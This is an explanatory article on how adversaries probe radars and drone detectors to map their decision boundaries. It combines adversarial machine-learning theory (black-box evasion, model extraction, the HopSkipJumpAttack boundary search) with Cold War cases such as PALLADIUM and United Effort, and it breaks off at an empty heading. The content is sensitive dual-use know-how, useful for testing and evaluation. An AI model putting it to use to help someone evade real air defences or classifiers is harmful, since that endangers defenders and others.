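# How adversaries probe fielded weapons and sensors to learn their decision boundaries

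## What does it mean to probe a system's decision boundary?

Many weapons and sensors make a yes-or-no decision about each input they receive. An air-defence radar declares a target or doesn't, and a drone detector raises an alarm or stays quiet. The *decision boundary* separates the inputs such a system reacts to from those it ignores. An adversary rarely knows where that boundary lies, but can often learn something about it by showing the system an object and watching what happens. An input presented for this purpose is a *probe*, or query.

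The practice of probing is older than machine learning. In the early 1960s, the CIA made false aircraft appear on Soviet radars to learn how small an echo the operators would notice. Poteat, one of the project's engineers, recalled this decades later in *Engineering in the CIA*. The vocabulary is newer and comes mostly from computer-security research on spam filters and image classifiers. Probing matters to people who test weapons because a test held before *first contact*, the first time an enemy can observe the system in operation, measures performance against an enemy who has not yet had a chance to learn its decision boundary.

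### A detector with a threshold

A radar receives a signal mixed with noise and compares it with a threshold. According to *Detection Theory*, a US Air Force Academy course reading, the radar declares a target if the signal is above the threshold and noise if it is below. A miss occurs when a real target's signal stays under the threshold, and a false alarm occurs when noise alone crosses it. Detectors that learn from data often have the same structure. For example, the drone-listening system described in *EchoHawk* (2026) applies a threshold to a learned estimate of the probability that a drone is present.

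An imaginary air-defence detector, far simpler than any real one, reduces every object to a signature of two numbers, radar echo strength and speed, each on a scale from 0 to 10. It adds them to get a score and reacts when the score is 8 or more. It reacts to a jet with echo 6 and speed 6, which scores 12, but not to a gull with echo 1 and speed 2, which scores 3. The decision boundary is the straight line where echo plus speed equals 8.

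The enemy's choice of drones is limited. Suppose that an attack drone with a useful payload has an echo of at least 2, and that it must have a speed of at least 3 to be of military use. On a chart of echo against speed, the drones within those limits that score under 8 fill a small triangle with corners at (2, 3), (5, 3) and (2, 6). This is the *failure region*, the set of inputs an enemy can produce on which the system fails.

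The defender could close this gap by lowering the threshold to 5, but every large bird or light aircraft that scores between 5 and 8 would then set off an alarm. No threshold gives both a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate unless the signal is well above the noise. According to USAFA, detecting a steady target 90% of the time, with one false alarm in a million, requires a signal roughly 13 decibels (about twenty times) above the noise, or around 21 decibels if the target's echo fluctuates. So a gap of this kind need not be a design error, since defenders often accept one to keep the number of false alarms tolerable.

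Noise also blurs the boundary. An object that scores close to 8 may draw a reaction one day and none the next, so a real detector's boundary is a band across which the probability of a reaction rises from near zero to near one. An enemy working close to the boundary has to repeat probes to be sure of the result.

### Questions and answers

A *black-box attack* uses only a system's inputs and observed outputs, without knowledge of its internals. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this the most practical kind of attack on machine learning because it goes through interfaces that exist for normal use (NIST, 2025). An air-defence detector's interface is the airspace it watches, so anyone who can fly an object through that airspace can submit an input.

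An adversary can also probe a system by capturing it. *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Bastian, 2022), a US Army Cyber Institute briefing, gives the example of an adversary who seizes a hardened device and can feed it inputs but cannot read its parameters. The briefing also describes a weaker position, the "hidden box", in which the adversary has only assumptions about how the system behaves. An enemy is usually in this position before first contact and moves into the black-box position by watching the system react.

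How much an enemy learns from each probe depends on what the system reveals in response. *Hard-label feedback* gives only the decision, such as engaged or not engaged. *Score feedback* also shows how confident the system was. In the example, drones at (6, 6) and (5, 3) both draw a reaction, so they look alike under hard-label feedback. Score feedback would show 12 for the first and 8 for the second, so the enemy would know that the second drone was barely over the threshold and that a slight change might bring it under. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, sorts attacks partly by this difference and adds a middle category, in which the system returns scores for only its few most likely answers. A fielded weapon doesn't display its score, though an observer may detect signs of it. Silence is also informative, because a radar reports a detection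 only when the energy exceeds the threshold, as IEEE's *Radar Detection* describes.

These concepts carry over to weapons, but the query counts from laboratory studies may not. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, found that existing research considers attacks that need unimpeded access to the underlying model, and judged such attacks unlikely to be practical against deployed systems with ordinary protections. It also names attacks that need no such access. An adversary can alter the scene in front of the sensor, or force the system to respond to many sensor inputs and so expose its limitations. For example, an adversary can't submit a thousand images an hour to an enemy radar, but could fly a few drones past it.

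### One gap or the whole map

*Evasion* means finding an input that the system wrongly ignores or misclassifies. In the example, an enemy evades the detector by finding one buildable drone that scores under 8, such as one at (4, 3.5). *Model extraction* means building a copy of the system's decision rule from its outputs. In the example, the enemy would have to learn that the detector adds two numbers with equal weight and reacts when the total reaches 8.

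Evasion asks for less, and Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, made the difference precise. Their adversary has an ideal input, here the fast jet at (6, 6), and pays a cost $A(x)$ for every departure from it. The *minimal adversarial cost* is the lowest cost at which the detector $f$ stops reacting:

$$\mathrm{MAC}(f,A)=\inf_{x\in\mathcal{X}_f^-}A(x),$$

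where $\mathcal{X}_f^-$ is the set of inputs that the detector ignores. If cost is the total number of points given up in echo and speed, the minimal cost in the example is 4, because the jet has to come down from 12 to just under 8. The adversary does not insist on the minimum. Any ignored input with a cost of at most $(1+\epsilon)$ times the minimum will do. With $\epsilon$ at 0.25 the limit is 5, and the drone at (4, 3.5), which costs 4.5, qualifies.

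The result covers detectors for which one side of the boundary is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on that side never leaves it. For these, Nelson and colleagues give search methods for several natural measures of cost whose number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features in the signature. Learning the whole boundary of a general convex set can take a number that grows exponentially. The reason lies in what the adversary may leave unknown. After some probes, many different rules $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$ still fit all the answers. Someone who wants a copy has to keep asking until the surviving rules nearly agree everywhere. Someone who wants to get through needs only one input that works under all of them:

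$$\bigcap_{f\in\hat{\mathcal{F}}}\epsilon\text{-}IMAC(f,A)\neq\emptyset,$$

where $\epsilon\text{-}IMAC(f,A)$ is the set of good-enough evading inputs for rule $f$. An enemy whose drone at (4, 3.5) has flown past unnoticed may have no idea how the detector treats very fast objects with tiny echoes, and has no need to find out.

The two-number example understates the difference between evasion and extraction, because two points fix a straight line and extraction then takes almost as few probes as evasion. The difference grows when a signature has dozens or hundreds of features. The theorem also makes assumptions that favor the adversary, who knows which features count, may query any point, starts with one example from each side of the boundary, and faces a deterministic detector that does not change. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may not hold in every real setting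 and present them as a worst case. Several of them fail against a weapon, so the finding that evasion takes fewer probes than extraction carries over better than any particular count of probes.

Even a rough copy of the boundary can be useful. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) points out that an adversary cares only about the part of the input space that the system passes as legitimate. *Security Theater* (2018) adds that a straight-line approximation to a curved boundary is enough for an attack that succeeds less often, and the attacker can compensate by making more attempts. This approach suits a spammer better than an air force that loses an aircraft with every failure.

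An adversary can use the copy produced by extraction as a *substitute model*, testing attacks on it offline, where the defender doesn't see the failures. If the defender repairs one gap, the adversary can use the copy to find another.

### What a reliability figure measures

A statement such as "the detector is 96% reliable" sounds like a property of the detector alone. It is the share of successes over inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and it belongs to the detector and the distribution together. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, a paper with two co-authors from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, write the probability of a misclassification per input as

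$$\lambda=\int_{x\in\mathcal{X}} I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx .$$

Here $I(x)$ is 1 if the system gets input $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and $Op(x)$, the *operational profile*, is the probability that $x$ is the next input. Reliability is $1-\lambda$. If the tester divides the input space into small cells, the integral becomes a sum, $\lambda=\sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i$, which weights each cell's failure rate $\lambda_i$ by the probability $Op_i$ that an input falls in that cell.

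Suppose that testers fly a mix of drones against the imaginary detector, that 4% of the flights fall in the triangle, and that the detector misses all of those and catches the rest. Then $\lambda$ is 0.04 and the reliability is 96%. If an enemy finds the triangle and sends every drone through it, the triangle's weight rises from 0.04 to 1 and reliability falls to zero. The detector's failure rate in each cell is the same as before, but the enemy now sets the weights.

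Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary accuracy testing assumes a test set that represents the operational profile, and that this may not hold in practice, partly because the profile may be unknown or change later. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) names two ways an attacker can break the usual statistical assumptions. The attacker can choose unusual inputs, or find one input that causes a mistake and send it repeatedly. A tester who treats engagements as independent trials expects a chance miss to have little bearing on the next attempt, but an enemy who repeats what worked makes another miss far more likely.

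An overall detection rate can hide large differences between types of target. *Detection of sUAS in Urban Environments using Multi-Antenna Micro-Doppler Radar* (2026) reports detection rates from 0.60 to 0.97 for five small drones in clear line of sight. The average for an even mix of the five is about 0.81, but an opponent who happened to own only the type that is hardest to detect would face a rate of 0.60 without any probing.

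Omitting a kind of input from the test altogether can make the result more misleading. *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (2026) examined a detector that listens for the radio link between a drone and its controller. On scans with a working link and scans with only background signals, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on the two kinds) was 0.992. The researchers then gave it 60 scans of a kind missing from that comparison, in which a controller was present but no drone was linked to it. The detector wrongly confirmed a link in 30 of them, including 19 of the 20 scans for one make of drone, although nobody had designed the scans to fool it. These errors are false alarms, while those in the air-defence example are misses, but both show that measured accuracy depends on the mix of inputs in the test.

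*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) proposes that evaluators write down a model of the adversary, derive from it the inputs the system would meet under attack, and test on those. By Bastian's account, most AI developers who think about resilience at all still think about expected inputs rather than probing. A *pre-contact estimate*, a reliability figure measured before first contact, can overstate later performance, and by how much is a separate statistical question.

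### Reconnaissance, saturation and jamming

Other hostile acts look like probing, and the differences matter because the remedies differ.

Ordinary reconnaissance establishes where a system is and what it emits. Poteat describes a programme that combined this with probing. American engineers located Soviet early-warning radars by picking up their signals reflected from the moon, and specially equipped aircraft measured the radars' power and coverage. These measurements didn't show what the radar crews would react to, so the CIA team sent in false targets of known size and looked for the smallest one that the Soviets reported. Hiding or moving a radar makes reconnaissance harder, but it does much less against an enemy who has already learned what the radar misses.

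Saturation means sending more objects than the defender can handle. If 60 drones arrive, each scoring 12, and the defender has 10 interceptors, at least 50 get through even though the detector was right every time. The defender has too few interceptors, so moving the decision boundary would not help. NIST makes a similar distinction for software between attacks on availability, which stop a system from giving timely service, and attacks on integrity, which make it give wrong answers. One raid can both saturate a defense and probe it, since whoever watches a mass attack also sees which objects the defender left alone.

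Noise jamming raises the noise against which a radar has to pick out an echo, which shortens the range of any threshold detector, wherever its threshold lies. The jammer needs to know the radar's frequency but not its decision rule. A naval weapons course text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists noise jamming separately from deception and false-target generation. False targets are closer to probing, and the CIA's were probes because the team used the reactions to choose what to learn next. A false target used only to confuse a radar crew is not a probe if nobody records the response.

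### Two rates

The rest of the subject depends on how fast the adversary learns and how fast the defender changes the system. Much of the theory covers only the adversary's learning. Nelson and colleagues, for example, assume that the classifier stays fixed while the adversary searches, but in war the defender may change it.

In a hypothetical case, an adversary needs 30 probes to find a usable gap and can make 10 a week, so the search takes three weeks. If the defender changes the detector every twelve weeks, the adversary has nine weeks to exploit the gap. If the defender changes it every two weeks, and each change makes the earlier answers worthless, the search never finishes. The *query budget* is the number of probes an adversary can make before the system changes or the campaign ends. Suya and colleagues note that in civilian settings, rate limits, money and the wish to avoid suspicion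 can all reduce it.

That proviso about worthless answers is important. Suppose the defender lowers the imaginary detector's threshold from 8 to 7. The drone at (4, 3.5) scores 7.5, so the detector now catches it, and an enemy who knew only that gap has to start searching again. But an enemy who had extracted the rule knows that the boundary is still a straight line with the same slope. A few more probes would show how far it had moved, and the detector still misses drones in part of the triangle.

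## What do a system's reactions give away?

An enemy always knows whether the imaginary detector has reacted. With a real system, an enemy has to infer the decision from something observable from a distance, such as a missile trail, a new radar signal or a burst of radio traffic. A *feedback channel* is any observable reaction from which an adversary infers a decision. The channels differ in the equipment they require, their speed and the resources each observation uses. None of them reveals the decision boundary directly, because several more steps lie between what a sensor picks up and how its crew responds.

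### Five feedback channels

A shot is the clearest reaction. To observe one, the enemy needs only a lookout within sight or a probe that keeps transmitting until the missile arrives, and either gives an answer within seconds or minutes. A probe that the system detects or engages is called a *flagged query*, and one lost to a missile is the most expensive kind. Because the enemy usually loses the probe when the system fires, a cheap drone makes a better probe than a crewed aircraft. A lost probe is weaker evidence if nobody saw what hit it, since a gun crew aiming by eye may have shot it down while the missile battery nearby did not react.

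A radar often reacts before anyone fires. It may switch on, or go from searching a wide sector to tracking one object, which changes its signal. To recognise the radar and its mode, the enemy needs a receiver within range of the signal and enough earlier recordings for comparison. The enemy can get this information within seconds, and the probe may not have to enter missile range. *Tactics and Techniques of Electronic Warfare*, Nalty's official history of the American air war over Vietnam, gives an example from 24 July 1965. An RB-66C reconnaissance aircraft detected the radar of a Soviet-designed SA-2 missile battery, the second such detection in two days. SA-2 missiles shot down an American F-4C fighter the same day.

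Observers can use this channel only when the radar is transmitting. In *Quality ELINT*, a CIA article on measuring Soviet radars from aircraft, Nance (1968) notes that the radars might not transmit when or in the direction the observers wanted. Some of the measurement projects took fewer than six missions and others more than 40. Cameras and microphones transmit nothing, so a system built on them produces no reactions of this kind. Radars that adapt their signals to the target produce many such reactions, but they are harder to interpret.

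A defender's radio reports can reveal much more than a yes or no. The enemy needs a station that can intercept them and people who understand the language and any codes. Gaining that access may take years, and the defender can end it by changing the codes. While it lasts, each answer takes little effort to get and can arrive almost at once. Poteat (2014), in *Scientific and Technical Intelligence*, describes an American RB-47 aircraft over the Sea of Japan that abruptly dropped 5,000 feet and climbed back. A nearby listening post of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, confirmed that the Soviets had noticed and reported the change. Poteat took this as proof that the Soviet early-warning radar known as Tall King could measure height, but a separate height-finding radar could have supplied the figure.

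A defender may also respond by launching fighters, turning a ship or moving a launcher. The enemy needs radar, satellites or lookouts to see this, and the response takes minutes or hours. The enemy risks little if the probe stays out of the fighters' reach. Such a manoeuvre usually means that a commander believed the sensor's report and thought it worth acting on, so it is evidence about the command as well as the sensor.

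An evader most wants to see no reaction, but that result is the hardest to interpret. The enemy loses the least because the probe comes home, but confirming the result takes the longest and requires the most equipment. The enemy has to wait until every chance to react has passed, and an observer who watches only for missiles can't tell whether the radar missed the probe or quietly tracked it all the way. The enemy also needs some assurance that the probe came within the sensor's view.

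### From input to reaction

In a typical air-defence system, a sensor registers energy, a tracker joins successive detections into a path, and a classifier assigns the path to a category such as aircraft or bird. An operator then decides whether to believe the display. To fire, the crew needs permission under the rules of engagement and a loaded launcher with the target in range. The defender's testers can record the output of every stage. An enemy usually sees only the system's final reaction, which depends on more than the classifier's label.

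When a probe flight draws no reaction, the sensor may have missed it, the crew may have seen it and chosen to ignore it, or the crew may have wanted to fire but couldn't. The next flight may go very differently depending on which is true. If the sensor is blind to a small drone, it will probably miss the same drone tomorrow. A crew that ignored an unarmed drone may start firing at identical ones the day after one carries a bomb. If the battery had run out of missiles, a single truck can resupply it overnight.

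Suppose the imaginary detector catches a certain drone on 90% of its flights, and its crew has both permission to fire and a missile ready on half of them, regardless of what the detector does. Out of every 100 flights, the crew fires on 45 and stays quiet on 55. The detector missed the drone on only 10 of those 55, or about 18%. An enemy who took each quiet flight as proof that the detector missed the drone would be wrong more than four times out of five. Repeating the flight helps against chance misses, but not if the crew stays quiet for a lasting reason, such as having no missiles.

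A positive reaction can also mislead when it is correctly observed but attributed to the wrong feature of the input. Poteat recalls American submarine captains asking how Chinese radar could detect something as small as a periscope. His group told them that it couldn't, and that the radar was probably detecting an electronics mast raised behind the periscope, about as big as a totem pole. The detections stopped when the submarines lowered their masts. The captains learned the true cause only by changing one feature and leaving the rest alone.

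A crew can also react to a target that isn't there. In August 1964 two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported an attack by torpedo boats that appeared only on radar and sonar. Poteat's superiors asked him whether someone could have faked the radar contacts. He had little to go on and accepted the radar operator's word. He later learned that the night had been stormy, with rough seas, and that the blips had never formed steady tracks towards the ships. He concluded that no boats had attacked. Anyone trying to learn the destroyers' decision boundary from their behaviour that night would have recorded a violent reaction without a real target to match it to.

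### PALLADIUM

The design of the CIA's PALLADIUM project dealt with several of these ambiguities. The project grew out of OXCART, the programme to replace the U-2 spy plane with an aircraft that flew at more than three times the speed of sound. According to Poteat, President Eisenhower would not allow OXCART flights over the Soviet Union unless the CIA could prove that Soviet radars wouldn't detect the aircraft. Listening to a radar could show how much power it transmitted, but not how faint an echo its receiver could detect or how good its operators were, because neither produces a signal to intercept.

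A radar calculates distance from the time its pulse takes to return. PALLADIUM's equipment received the pulse, delayed it and sent it back, so that a ghost aircraft appeared on the radar screen. Smooth changes in the delay made the ghost move, and the engineers could give it the echo of anything from a large aircraft to a nearly invisible one. Poteat says it was harder to find out which ghosts the Soviets could see. The team considered several reactions before discovering that certain Soviet communications links revealed detection and tracking as they happened. After that, every operation had a CIA team to run the ghost, an NSA team to listen and a military support team. They worked against radars around the world, from land bases, ships and submarines.

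The operation that Poteat describes most fully took place off Cuba during the missile crisis of 1962. It was meant to measure the sensitivity of the radar that guided the SA-2. A destroyer carrying the PALLADIUM equipment stayed beyond the horizon of the Soviet radars near Havana, with only its antenna showing above it. The equipment was to create a radar ghost that looked like an American fighter coming from Key West. A Navy submarine that had slipped into Havana Bay was to surface and release balloons carrying metal spheres of different sizes into the ghost's path. The planners expected the early-warning radar operators to report the intruder and the missile crews to switch on their own radar, ready to fire. The crews would then see the spheres and report them. Russian and Spanish linguists aboard the destroyer listened for those reports.

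This was a threshold search on a fielded sensor and its crew. The probes were spheres that varied in radar cross-section, or how large an object appears on radar. Each sphere was either reported or not, which is a hard-label answer, and the smallest one reported marked the estimated threshold.

The ghost aircraft gave the crews a reason to switch on the SA-2 radar, point it the right way and talk about what they saw. Without the ghost, silence after the submarine released the spheres might have meant only that the radar was off. Once the NSA team had heard the crews reporting the ghost, their failure to report a sphere was much better evidence that it was too small for the radar to detect.

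This was still not proof, because a crew expecting an air attack might see a small, slow object and not report it. The smallest sphere reported may therefore have been larger than the smallest sphere detected. That error is dangerous because it would lead an aircraft designer to conclude that a larger echo was safe. Tension may have had the opposite effect. Poteat adds in the later of his two accounts that Cuban fighters had fired on a Liberian-registered freighter the day before, so the crews may have watched their screens more closely than they would have in a quiet month. In either case, the operation measured the combined performance of radar and crew on one day.

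Cuban fighters also took off to intercept the ghost, and the operators kept it just ahead of them. Then the NSA team heard a pilot tell his controllers that he had the intruder in sight and was about to open fire. Poteat nodded to the engineer, who switched the ghost off. The pilot had reported seeing an aircraft that wasn't there, presumably because his controllers had told him where to look. The NSA team could discount his report because they knew the radar target was fake. Otherwise, the radar track and the pilot's sighting would have looked like independent evidence of a real aircraft.

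Poteat's team concluded that Soviet radars would detect and track OXCART as soon as it came over the horizon. The Americans had learned roughly where the radars' decision boundary lay and that their aircraft was on the detectable side. The finding also gave engineers a target for how small an aircraft had to appear on radar. Poteat says that two later stealth aircraft, the F-117 and B-2, eventually met the goals his group had set.

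Redesigning an aircraft to cross a radar's detection boundary is expensive. In a 1968 history quoted by The War Zone, Kelly Johnson, the Lockheed engineer in charge of OXCART's design, wrote that his team received orders in April 1963 to rebuild the aircraft's sharp edges to do better against the Tall King radar. He called the change expensive and, in the end, undesirable. He doesn't say in the quoted passage whether PALLADIUM prompted it.

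The participants' accounts conflict. Poteat's two versions, published fifteen years apart, agree on the destroyer, the submarine, the spheres and the Cuban pilot. But T. D. Barnes, a radar specialist who also worked on PALLADIUM, says in The War Zone's *Area 51 Veteran And CIA Electronic Warfare Pioneer Weigh In* that the equipment was aboard a C-97 aircraft and that the pilot who claimed to see the ghost was a Russian in a MiG-15. In an earlier oral history, *Interview with T. D. Barnes* (2007), he describes an aircraft that flew towards Cuba with an American Hawk missile inside it, its nose cone removed and its radar seeker switched on. The other side jammed the seeker, and the crew recorded the jamming and tuned the missile to resist it, until the defenders began shooting. Barnes places this before his posting to Germany in 1961, so he may be describing an earlier operation under the same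 name.

Poteat's account also conflicts with Nance's dates. Poteat says that precise measurements of the radars' power made it possible to set the ghost's apparent size. Nance dates the first overseas flights of the precision equipment to 1963, after the missile crisis, preceded only by a cruder attempt on a different radar in 1958. Either the ghost's apparent size in 1962 was less exact than Poteat remembers, or he has combined events from two periods. This discrepancy matters less for the spheres, because a metal sphere's echo can be calibrated beforehand without knowing the enemy radar's power.

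Documentary evidence from the time is thinner. *Briefing for ONE* (Miller, 1964), a heavily redacted CIA memorandum, records a briefing on OXCART's vulnerability and on special measurements, but its legible parts don't mention PALLADIUM. Poteat founded the project and was present, so his account of the Cuban operation deserves the most weight, but he wrote it from memory more than thirty years later. He doesn't give the sizes of the spheres or say how many the crews reported, so the precision of the search is unknown.

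### United Effort

Three years later the Americans provoked the SA-2 again, this time to learn how its missile worked. The system's ground radar tracks the missile by following a beacon on it, and a proximity fuze, which emits its own radar-like signal, sets off the warhead close to the target. *An Elint Vigil, Unmanned*, a declassified CIA article by Soohoo, explains why these signals were the main intelligence targets for countermeasure developers. Developers who understood the fuze could make the warhead explode at a harmless distance, and by jamming the beacon they could keep the ground computer from locating the missile correctly.

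The fuze signal appears only in the last moments before the explosion, so the best place to record it was aboard the target. In a programme code-named United Effort, the US Strategic Air Command sent pilotless Ryan Model 147 jets over North Vietnam as bait. Each carried equipment to receive the missile's signals and relay them to a crewed aircraft at a safer distance. An amplifier gave the small drone the radar echo of a U-2 to make it a more attractive target. The details of the individual flights come from *In 1966, U.S. Air Force Drones Tricked North Vietnamese Missileers*, a retelling in The National Interest that draws partly on the recollections of Ryan employees, so they are less well supported than if they came from an official history.

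The programme began badly. Ground gunners shot down the first drone on 20 August 1965, before any missile battery reacted to it, and another on 31 August. The second flight would have yielded nothing anyway, because the relay aircraft's equipment had broken down. On 16 October a drone's receiver and amplifier both failed twenty seconds after launch. It flew a loop over North Vietnam, drew no missiles and landed safely by parachute. The drones flown on 20 October and 6 November were destroyed, and their flights yielded some SA-2 signals but not the fuze's. Other accounts count these two flights and the 16 October flight as failures. A Ryan manager then traced the trouble to overheating, and the last drone went back to the United States for repair.

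On 13 February 1966 the drone flew again. A missile battery fired at it, and the drone relayed the missile's fuze signal to an EB-66 electronic-warfare aircraft just before being destroyed. Eugene Fubini, a senior Pentagon research official, called the flight the most significant contribution to electronic reconnaissance in twenty years.

According to The National Interest, the Navy passed the data to a California company, Applied Technology, which three months later began fitting fighters with the AN/APR-26, a receiver that warned crews of SA-2 signals. The company later built 250 a month. The radio commands that guide the missile are a more plausible basis for the warning than the fuze recording, which the magazine presents as the breakthrough behind the receiver. The commands begin much earlier, while the fuze signal begins moments before the explosion and gives a pilot almost no time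 to turn. Poteat says that a warning receiver his group had developed for the U-2 became the basis of Wild Weasel, the Air Force system for hunting SA-2 sites.

### Learning a signal and learning a boundary

United Effort and PALLADIUM both used false or disguised targets to provoke the SA-2, but they sought different kinds of knowledge. *ELINT A Scientific System*, another CIA article, explains how analysts use a signal's physical characteristics, such as frequency, pulse length and pulse rate, to identify a radar, estimate its range and judge how susceptible it is to countermeasures. One clean recording may be enough to measure these characteristics. The designers of United Effort's drone did not need to know how small an echo the missile crews would ignore. They gave the drone a U-2's echo to put it well within the range of echo sizes that drew fire.

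An observer can sometimes record a signal without presenting any input. Soohoo describes an automatic receiver, designed for a site about twelve miles away, that would wait for the faint energy leaking from SA-2 missiles during maintenance checks. The checks took place roughly every six months, and each signal might last a few seconds. The receiver could wait for months without giving the missile crews anything to react to. Nance reports an intermediate case, in which a C-97 over the Gulf of Tonkin measured the SA-2's radar while American aircraft were attacking the Hanoi and Haiphong area. The raids gave the crews a reason to transmit, so the C-97 only had to listen.

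Learning a boundary takes pairs of inputs and reactions. The observer must know what the system was looking at each time and have examples from both sides of the boundary. United Effort accidentally produced an example from each side. The drone drew missiles when its amplifier worked, but drew none on 16 October, when the amplifier was not working. Dale Weaver of Ryan said that the drone "didn't look like anything the North Vietnamese wanted to waste a missile on". That explanation assumes the crews saw the drone and ignored it. They may not have seen it, because a Model 147 without the amplifier had a small radar echo, or the nearest battery may have been unable to fire. Nobody had designed the flight to distinguish between these possibilities, as the PALLADIUM team had done with its tests.

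The two kinds of knowledge also damage a reliability figure in different ways. An enemy who has learned the boundary changes only the weights $Op_i$ in the sum $\lambda=\sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i$, whereas one who has learned a signal can raise the failure rates $\lambda_i$, because a jammed missile may miss an aircraft it would otherwise have hit. A tester can look for the first kind of damage by flying a different mix of targets against the same system, but will see the second only if the targets also carry the countermeasures that the recorded signal made possible.

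## How does a black-box query attack find the boundary?

The PALLADIUM team off Cuba varied only one feature, the size of a metal sphere. Most detectors combine several features, and an image classifier combines thousands, so an adversary also has to learn which features to change and in what proportion. Computer-security researchers have published many algorithms to do this, mostly for image classifiers that can be queried through a computer interface.

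For example, a second imaginary detector gives an object with echo strength $s$ and speed $v$ a score of $2s+v$ and reacts when the score is 10 or more. The enemy knows that echo and speed matter but doesn't know their weights or the threshold. The enemy wants to fly a drone at $(s, v) = (7, 8)$, which scores 22, so it looks for the smallest change that gets the drone past the detector.

### Three families of attack

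*Score-based search* requires access to the detector's score. Suppose the enemy could read it and saw that the drone at (7, 8) scores 22. Raising the drone's echo by 0.1 brings the score to 22.2, while raising its speed by 0.1 brings it to 22.1. After three probes the enemy knows that echo counts for twice as much as speed. Early score-based attacks measured the effect of one pixel value at a time, as Cheng, Singh and colleagues recount in *Sign-OPT* (2019). Other methods instead try a random change and keep it if the score moves the right way. In 2023 Suya and colleagues rated efficient random search the best method for attacks that must keep their changes within a fixed size.

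*Hard-label search* uses only the system's decision. All three probes above would draw a reaction, so under hard-label feedback they would reveal nothing about the weights. The decision changes only when an input crosses the boundary, as Xu, Cheng and colleagues point out in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025), so the search has to find the boundary first and then stay close to it.

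The third approach is to train a substitute model to reproduce the system's reactions to a set of probes. The enemy can see all of the substitute's internals, so it looks for evading inputs there. An attack *transfers* if it also works on the real system. In the example, the enemy might draw a straight line that separates ten recorded reactions and silences, then calculate the drone nearest to (7, 8) that should go undetected, without another flight. But many lines can separate the same ten points, and they may give different predictions where the enemy wants to fly. According to Suya and colleagues, transfer depends on how closely the substitute matches the real system around the relevant part of the boundary.

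Attackers can combine these methods by using a substitute to choose where a query attack starts or which directions it tries. They can then use the real system's answers to improve the substitute.

### Hard-label search, step by step

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) published *HopSkipJumpAttack*, a hard-label method that later researchers still use for comparison. The method needs a starting input that already evades the classifier. For an image, they blend in random noise until the classifier gets it wrong. In the example, a small, slow drone at (1, 2) works because it scores 4 and the detector ignores it.

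The attacker then bisects towards the input it wants. A drone at (4, 5), halfway between (1, 2) and (7, 8), scores 13 and draws a reaction, so the boundary must lie closer to the starting drone. The next midpoint, (2.5, 3.5), scores 8.5 and draws none. The one after that, (3.25, 4.25), scores 10.75 and draws a reaction. A few more probes bring the attacker to (3, 4), where the score is exactly 10.

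From (3, 4) the enemy needs to know which way the boundary runs. The attack makes many small changes in random directions, notes whether each draws a reaction, and averages the directions with a plus or minus sign for the answer:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b .$$

Here $x$ is the boundary point, each $u_b$ is a direction of length one, $\delta$ is the size of the change, and $B$ is the number of probes. The answer $\phi$ is $+1$ if the detector reacts and $-1$ if it doesn't. The formula reverses each direction that drew no reaction, so that all of them point towards detection, and then averages them. (Chen and colleagues assign $+1$ to successful evasion, which only reverses the average.) The average estimates the *normal*, the direction at right angles to the boundary, in which the score rises fastest. In the example the true normal is (2, 1).

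Suppose the enemy tries only four changes, each along one axis:

| Change from (3, 4) | Reaction? | Direction times answer |
|---|---|---|
| More echo | Yes | (1, 0) |
| Less echo | No | (1, 0) |
| More speed | Yes | (0, 1) |
| Less speed | No | (0, 1) |

The average is (0.5, 0.5), which points along (1, 1) and is about 18 degrees off. Hard labels don't show size, so extra echo gets the same $+1$ whether echo counts double or a hundredfold. Repeating these four probes would give the same wrong direction. If the enemy steps away from detection along (1, 1), it moves back down the line from (3, 4) towards (1, 2), and the next bisection ends at (3, 4) again.

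Diagonal changes supply the missing comparison between echo and speed. If the enemy adds some echo and removes the same amount of speed, the detector reacts, so echo counts for more. Adding the four diagonal directions to the original four moves the estimated normal to roughly (2.4, 1), about 4 degrees from the true one.

Random directions make such comparisons at every angle. Take any direction and its mirror image on the other side of the normal. Both draw the same answer, so their sideways parts cancel in the average, while their parts along the normal add up. With a handful of random probes the cancellation is poor, and it improves as the number grows. A formula from Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, makes this measurable. For $n$ error-free probes around a point on the boundary, with $d$ features, the expected cosine of the angle between the estimate and the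 true normal is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\pi(d-1)/(2n)}} .$$

A cosine of 1 would be a perfect estimate. With two features, four random probes give about 0.85, compared with 0.95 from the four axis-aligned ones. It takes about 14 random probes to reach 0.95 and 100 to reach 0.99. These figures are only a rough guide because the formula is an approximation suited to inputs with many features. Under the formula, the number of probes needed for a given accuracy grows almost in proportion to the number of features, which is one reason attacks on images can take thousands of queries.

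With the better estimate, the enemy steps away from detection to, say, (1.2, 3.25), and bisects towards (7, 8) again, ending near (2.7, 4.5). This point is 5.50 from the drone the enemy wants, down from 5.66. The closest undetected drone is just short of (2.2, 5.6), at a distance of 5.37, so one round has achieved about half of the possible improvement. The enemy has given up some echo to gain speed, which is the right trade against a detector that counts echo double. Further rounds repeat these steps.

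Chen and colleagues refine this method by starting with a long step and halving it until the new point evades. Bisection never lands exactly on the boundary, so one answer usually comes up more often than the other. They subtract the average answer from each one to reduce the resulting scatter in the estimate. They also prove that the expected estimate approaches the true normal as the changes get smaller, provided the boundary is smooth. The search may still miss the best gap overall and settle on one that no small change can improve.

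### What followed

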